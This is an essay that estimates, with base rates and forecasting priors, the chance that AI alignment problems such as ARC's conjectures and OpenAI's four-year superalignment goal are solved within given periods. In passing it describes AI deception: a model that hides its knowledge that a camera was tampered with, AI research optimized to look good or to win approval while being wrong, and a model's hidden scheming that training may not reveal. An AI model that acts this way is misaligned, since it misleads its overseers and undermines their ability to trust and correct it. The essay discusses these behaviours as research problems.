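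The Löbian obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose an AI system takes only actions it can prove are safe, and one possible action is handing over to an improved version of itself that follows the same rule. To trust this successor completely, the original system would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. Later work, including logical induction, gives systems some forms of trust in their future reasoning, but people can reasonably disagree about whether this resolves the original question.

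Eliciting latent knowledge is easier to explain than to formalize. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts what a security camera will show, to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though it has inferred that the footage no longer matches reality. The problem is to get the model to report the mismatch. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has since shifted its research towards the matching sampling principle.

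ARC has made the least progress in formalizing mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Even the matching sampling principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC cannot define exactly. Suppose a program checks 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets the output 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. If a simple first analysis had suggested an average of 0, a mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it is not allowed to assume that the unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones.

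The computational no-coincidence conjecture is the closest to an ordinary mathematical conjecture. As ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains, it concerns reversible circuits that scramble strings of 3n bits. For a given circuit, one can ask whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit scrambles them randomly, each output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, so there should be about 2ⁿ matches. For n = 10, that is 1,024 matches, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

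ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has no matches, there is a reason for it. More exactly, there should be a fast checking program that accepts some fairly short explanation for every circuit without matches, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, but it doesn't prove any of them.

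ARC first tried a simpler version of the circuit conjecture, about counting triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason. Its researchers have said they would want to revise the circuit conjecture if a clever trick made it trivial. Such a proof would end the measured wait, but ARC would still be looking for a way to explain the behaviour of neural networks.

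Six chosen questions can't give a reliable resolution rate. If logical uncertainty was open for two years, the six questions were open for a total of about 27 years, and one resolution in that time is a rate of 0.037 per year. The 95% range is about 0.001 to 0.2 per year, so the mean wait could be anywhere from five years to a thousand. Dating logical uncertainty from 1967 lowers the rate to 0.014, and treating logical induction as only a partial answer lowers it to zero. The selection is also a problem, since logical induction is on the list because it succeeded, and questions that researchers answered quickly or gave up on are missing.

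### OpenAI's four-year goal

In *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the plan was to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

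If the goal were a single conjecture with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of success within four years would be

1 − exp(−4λ)

The table applies this to the rates from earlier sections and adds two estimates from Laplace's rule, which uses only a question's age.

| Assumption | Rate per year | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures, half-life of 117 years | 0.0059 | 2.3% |
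| Famous conjectures, Hisano and Sornette | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| Laplace's rule, question open for 63 years | – | 5.9% |
| Laplace's rule, question open for 10 years | – | 27% |
| Kourovka Notebook, first decade | 0.083 | 28% |
| Rate needed for an even chance | 0.17 | 50% |
| Erdős database, September 2025 – October 2026 | 0.25 | 63% |

An even chance requires a rate about 17 times Hisano and Sornette's. That is well below the recent crude rate for Erdős problems, but the Erdős rate includes old proofs that people had overlooked. It also comes from the period when AI had begun to solve such problems, so nobody could have used it in 2023.

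The two results from Laplace's rule differ because alignment has no clear starting date. Ten years is a reasonable age for the modern research problem as of 2023. But Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. If the count starts with his warning, the question was 63 years old in 2023, and the rule gives it a 6% chance of being resolved within four years instead of 27%.

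None of these figures shows that OpenAI was wrong to set the goal. The company called it "incredibly ambitious", said that success was not guaranteed and gave no probability. It also had reasons for optimism that a base rate leaves out: promising ideas from early experiments, better ways of measuring progress and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models. To raise a 3.9% prior to 50%, this evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely if the problem was going to be solved within four years as if it wasn't. If the prior were the Kourovka rate, a factor of 2.5 would be enough.

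A rate per calendar year also doesn't account for whether people keep working on a problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Alignment research continued there and elsewhere, but the concentrated four-year effort described in the announcement did not take place.

At the end of 2026, half a year of the four-year period remained. As with the P versus NP forecasts, the chance for the whole period no longer applies once most of it has passed without a solution. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of success before July 2027 is 0.5%, and at 0.25 per year it is 12%.

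### When one solution isn't enough

Aligning superintelligence may require answers to several questions. The *Mike's-Eye View* lists one optional item and four that ARC's plan needs: methods for estimating a network's behaviour from its structure, tools for finding this structure during training, a way to handle real-world data, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for. The author considers the definition the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

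If each of the four problems has the same constant hazard rate, the chance of solving all of them within four years depends heavily on how they are connected.

| How the four problems are connected | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.083 | Rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea solves all four | 3.9% | 28% | 63% |
| Independent, with work on all four from the start | below 0.001% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Work on each can start only when the last is solved | below 0.001% | 0.04% | 1.9% |

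If the four problems are independent, an even chance of solving them all requires a rate of 0.46 a year for each, compared with 0.17 for a single problem. At 0.17 a year each, the chance of solving all four would be about 1 in 16.

Uncertainty about the rate also links the problems. Suppose all four have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.25. Each problem then has a 34% chance of being solved within four years. Multiplying the four chances gives a 1.3% chance that all four are solved in that time, but the correct figure is 8%, because solving one problem is evidence that the others have the high rate too. Forecasters who multiply the separate chances will therefore be too pessimistic about solving all the problems if they share a source of difficulty.

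Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* considers similar models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Requiring several separate achievements mainly lowers the chance of success in the first decades. This requirement made little difference to his forecast for 2036, because the models allow for some of the achievements having been made by 2020. Similarly, the calculation above is too pessimistic if researchers have already solved some of the four alignment problems without knowing that their solutions are good enough.

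A count of solved problems can also be misleading. Someone who has answered three of four questions isn't necessarily three-quarters of the way there. Cotton-Barratt points out that one part of a research question may hold nearly all of its difficulty, so progress on the other parts helps very little.

### Priors for problems of unknown difficulty

Davidson's report is a careful example of how to use base rates for something that has never happened. He chooses a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious work succeeds, and lowers it as years pass without success. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, his preferred version of the model gives the following chance of success in the next k years after n years of failure:

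k/(N − 1 + n + k)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance for the first year, and Davidson also rejects that figure. He uses four reference classes to find a better value. One is the list of famous conjectures from AI Impacts, which gives about 1/170. The others are ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, technologies that transform work and society, and technologies that scientists were working on in 2020. From these four he chooses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

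Applying his formula to an alignment question that has been open for ten years gives these chances of an answer within four more:

- 0.4% for a first-trial probability of 1/1000
- 1.3% for 1/300
- 2.2% for 1/170, the value from conjectures
- 3.5% for 1/100

Davidson chose these values for AGI, and alignment may be easier or harder. Although the conjectures have the best data of his four reference classes, he rates them the least informative because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. Theoretical alignment questions resemble conjectures more than AGI does, so the conjectures should get more weight for those questions. They should probably get less weight when the goal is a method that works on real systems.

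The possibility that a problem has no solution affects some priors much more than others. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson imagines giving a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. The failure to build AGI by 2020 would have raised the chance of impossibility to 92%, because Laplace's rule assigns a high probability to early success. For an alignment question open for ten years, the same 20/80 split gives a 73% chance that no solution exists and lowers the chance of a solution within four years from 27% to 7%. If a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/170 replaces Laplace's rule, the four-year chance falls only from 2.2% to 1.7%.

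Cotton-Barratt's method counts effort instead of years. A rough test for using it is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than about a 30% chance of containing the true value. Resolving Goldbach's conjecture and describing human values can both pass this test even if one is harder than the other.

For the same added effort, this approach gives a neglected problem a much higher chance of being solved than a famous one. Suppose that five people have worked on a theoretical alignment question for four years, for a total of 20 person-years, and that ten people will work on it for the next four. Total effort then triples, from 20 to 60 person-years. If the effort needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 20 and 20,000 person-years, the chance of success in those four years is log 3/log 1,000, or 16%. If a conjecture that has already received 10,000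 person-years gets the same additional 40, and the upper limit is again a thousand times the effort so far, the chance is 0.06%.

The rates from famous conjectures may therefore be far too low for a question that few people have studied. The same reasoning gives some support to OpenAI's 2023 plan. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike described the company's commitment as probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then. If the commitment had doubled total spending, and if the effort needed could be up to a thousand times what people had already spent, the chance of success would have been about 10%. With an upper limit of a million times, the chance would have been 5%.

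Cotton-Barratt's method has limits that matter for alignment. If part of the work is routine but unavoidable, such as testing a method on very large models, a solution is unlikely before that part is finished. If a slow solution is already known, the difficulty has an upper limit. He also treats past failure as evidence of difficulty, which assumes that people would have recognized success. Researchers may already have an alignment method that would work on superintelligence and be unable to tell, so the lack of an accepted solution is weaker evidence of difficulty than the lack of a proof is in mathematics.

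One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, called this kind of estimate "useless", arguing that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection has some force for alignment too, because a year in which five people think about a vague question isn't a trial of the same experiment as a year in which a thousand people test methods on real models.

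Davidson answers that his framework doesn't need the trials to be real. Its results depend on how probability is spread over the total time or effort required, and he thinks a more realistic model with similar inputs would give similar results. Cotton-Barratt adds that people who allocate money and effort are already judging difficulty, if only implicitly. Both points justify having a prior, but neither shows that it should be based on conjectures. For the four-year question, the reference classes above give probabilities from 0.4% to 63%, so the answer depends largely on the choice of class.

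To make some progress on this disagreement, Sempere proposed that experts choose semi-informative priors for events that will be settled within a few years, then check how often the events happen. Bad results would be a reason to stop using the method for alignment, though good results wouldn't prove that it works there.

### Will AI speed up alignment research as much as mathematics?

All of the low estimates come from a time when people did the research. OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on having AI do it instead, and the mathematical results of 2026 make that look more plausible than it did then. ARC is already using AI heavily. Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate its technical work, and he is hiring someone to lead that effort.

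The benefit of an automated researcher depends on how soon it arrives. Suppose building a trustworthy one has a rate of 0.25 a year, and solving the remaining problems afterwards also has a rate of 0.25 a year. The chance of finishing both within four years is 26%. If the automated researcher raises the second rate to 1 a year, the chance doubles to 52%. But if building it has a rate of only 0.01 a year, the chance stays below 4%, however much it speeds up the remaining work.

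Christiano expects AI to help, but not enough to make present work unnecessary. He worries that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop", optimized to look good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. Training a model to write proofs is easier because a computer can check each proof. Nobody has a similar test for whether a new definition captures what people mean by honesty. If human approval is the only signal, a model may learn to produce definitions that people approve of even if they are wrong.

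Outsiders could trust the proofs in OpenAI's October release that had complete Lean certificates, even if they didn't trust the company, provided that the formal statements were right. A large collection of AI-written essays on alignment would have no such checker, so somebody would have to read and judge each one.

This difference probably affects the first stage of a question most. Suppose researchers find a precise formulation of an alignment question at a rate of 0.1 a year, and then resolve it at the rate for famous conjectures, 0.01. The chance of finishing both within four years is 0.7%. Raising the second rate to 0.25, as AI may have done for Erdős problems, increases the chance to 13%. If AI could prove or refute every precise statement at once, the chance would be 33%, and it could rise further only if people or AI systems also found the formulation faster. The rate of 0.1 is invented,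 but any other rate would also set a limit.

ARC's recent work suggests that this limit can change. The *Mike's-Eye View* reports that the matching sampling principle has led to many concrete technical problems, and that progress on them has clarified the larger questions. One result is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random networks. A computer can test such a claim. ARC can also give problems of this kind to academics who know nothing about alignment, or presumably to an AI system.

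Better technical answers may still leave the larger question open. One doubt raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is whether ARC's explanations would reliably cover a model's hidden scheming, which may not affect the model's training performance. In a later reply, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the answers to most of these questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but might not be more comforting.

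Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His deadline is an event, so the order in which things happen matters more than the year. If ARC's success has a constant hazard rate λ and the arrival of such AI has a rate μ, the chance that ARC succeeds first is

λ/(λ + μ)

A 10% chance means that λ is one-ninth of μ. If AI made alignment research and AI development ten times faster, both events would happen sooner, but the chance would still be 10% because the ratio of λ to μ would be the same. The chance would rise if AI sped up alignment research more than AI development, but the lack of a checker for conceptual work is a reason to fear that it will speed up alignment research less.

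Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is betting on a specific technical claim. He doesn't give a number, but if that probability is one-half, a year without a clear failure would raise the chance of success from 10% to about 18%. By contrast, in a model based only on a problem's age, another year without a solution either leaves the forecast unchanged or lowers it.
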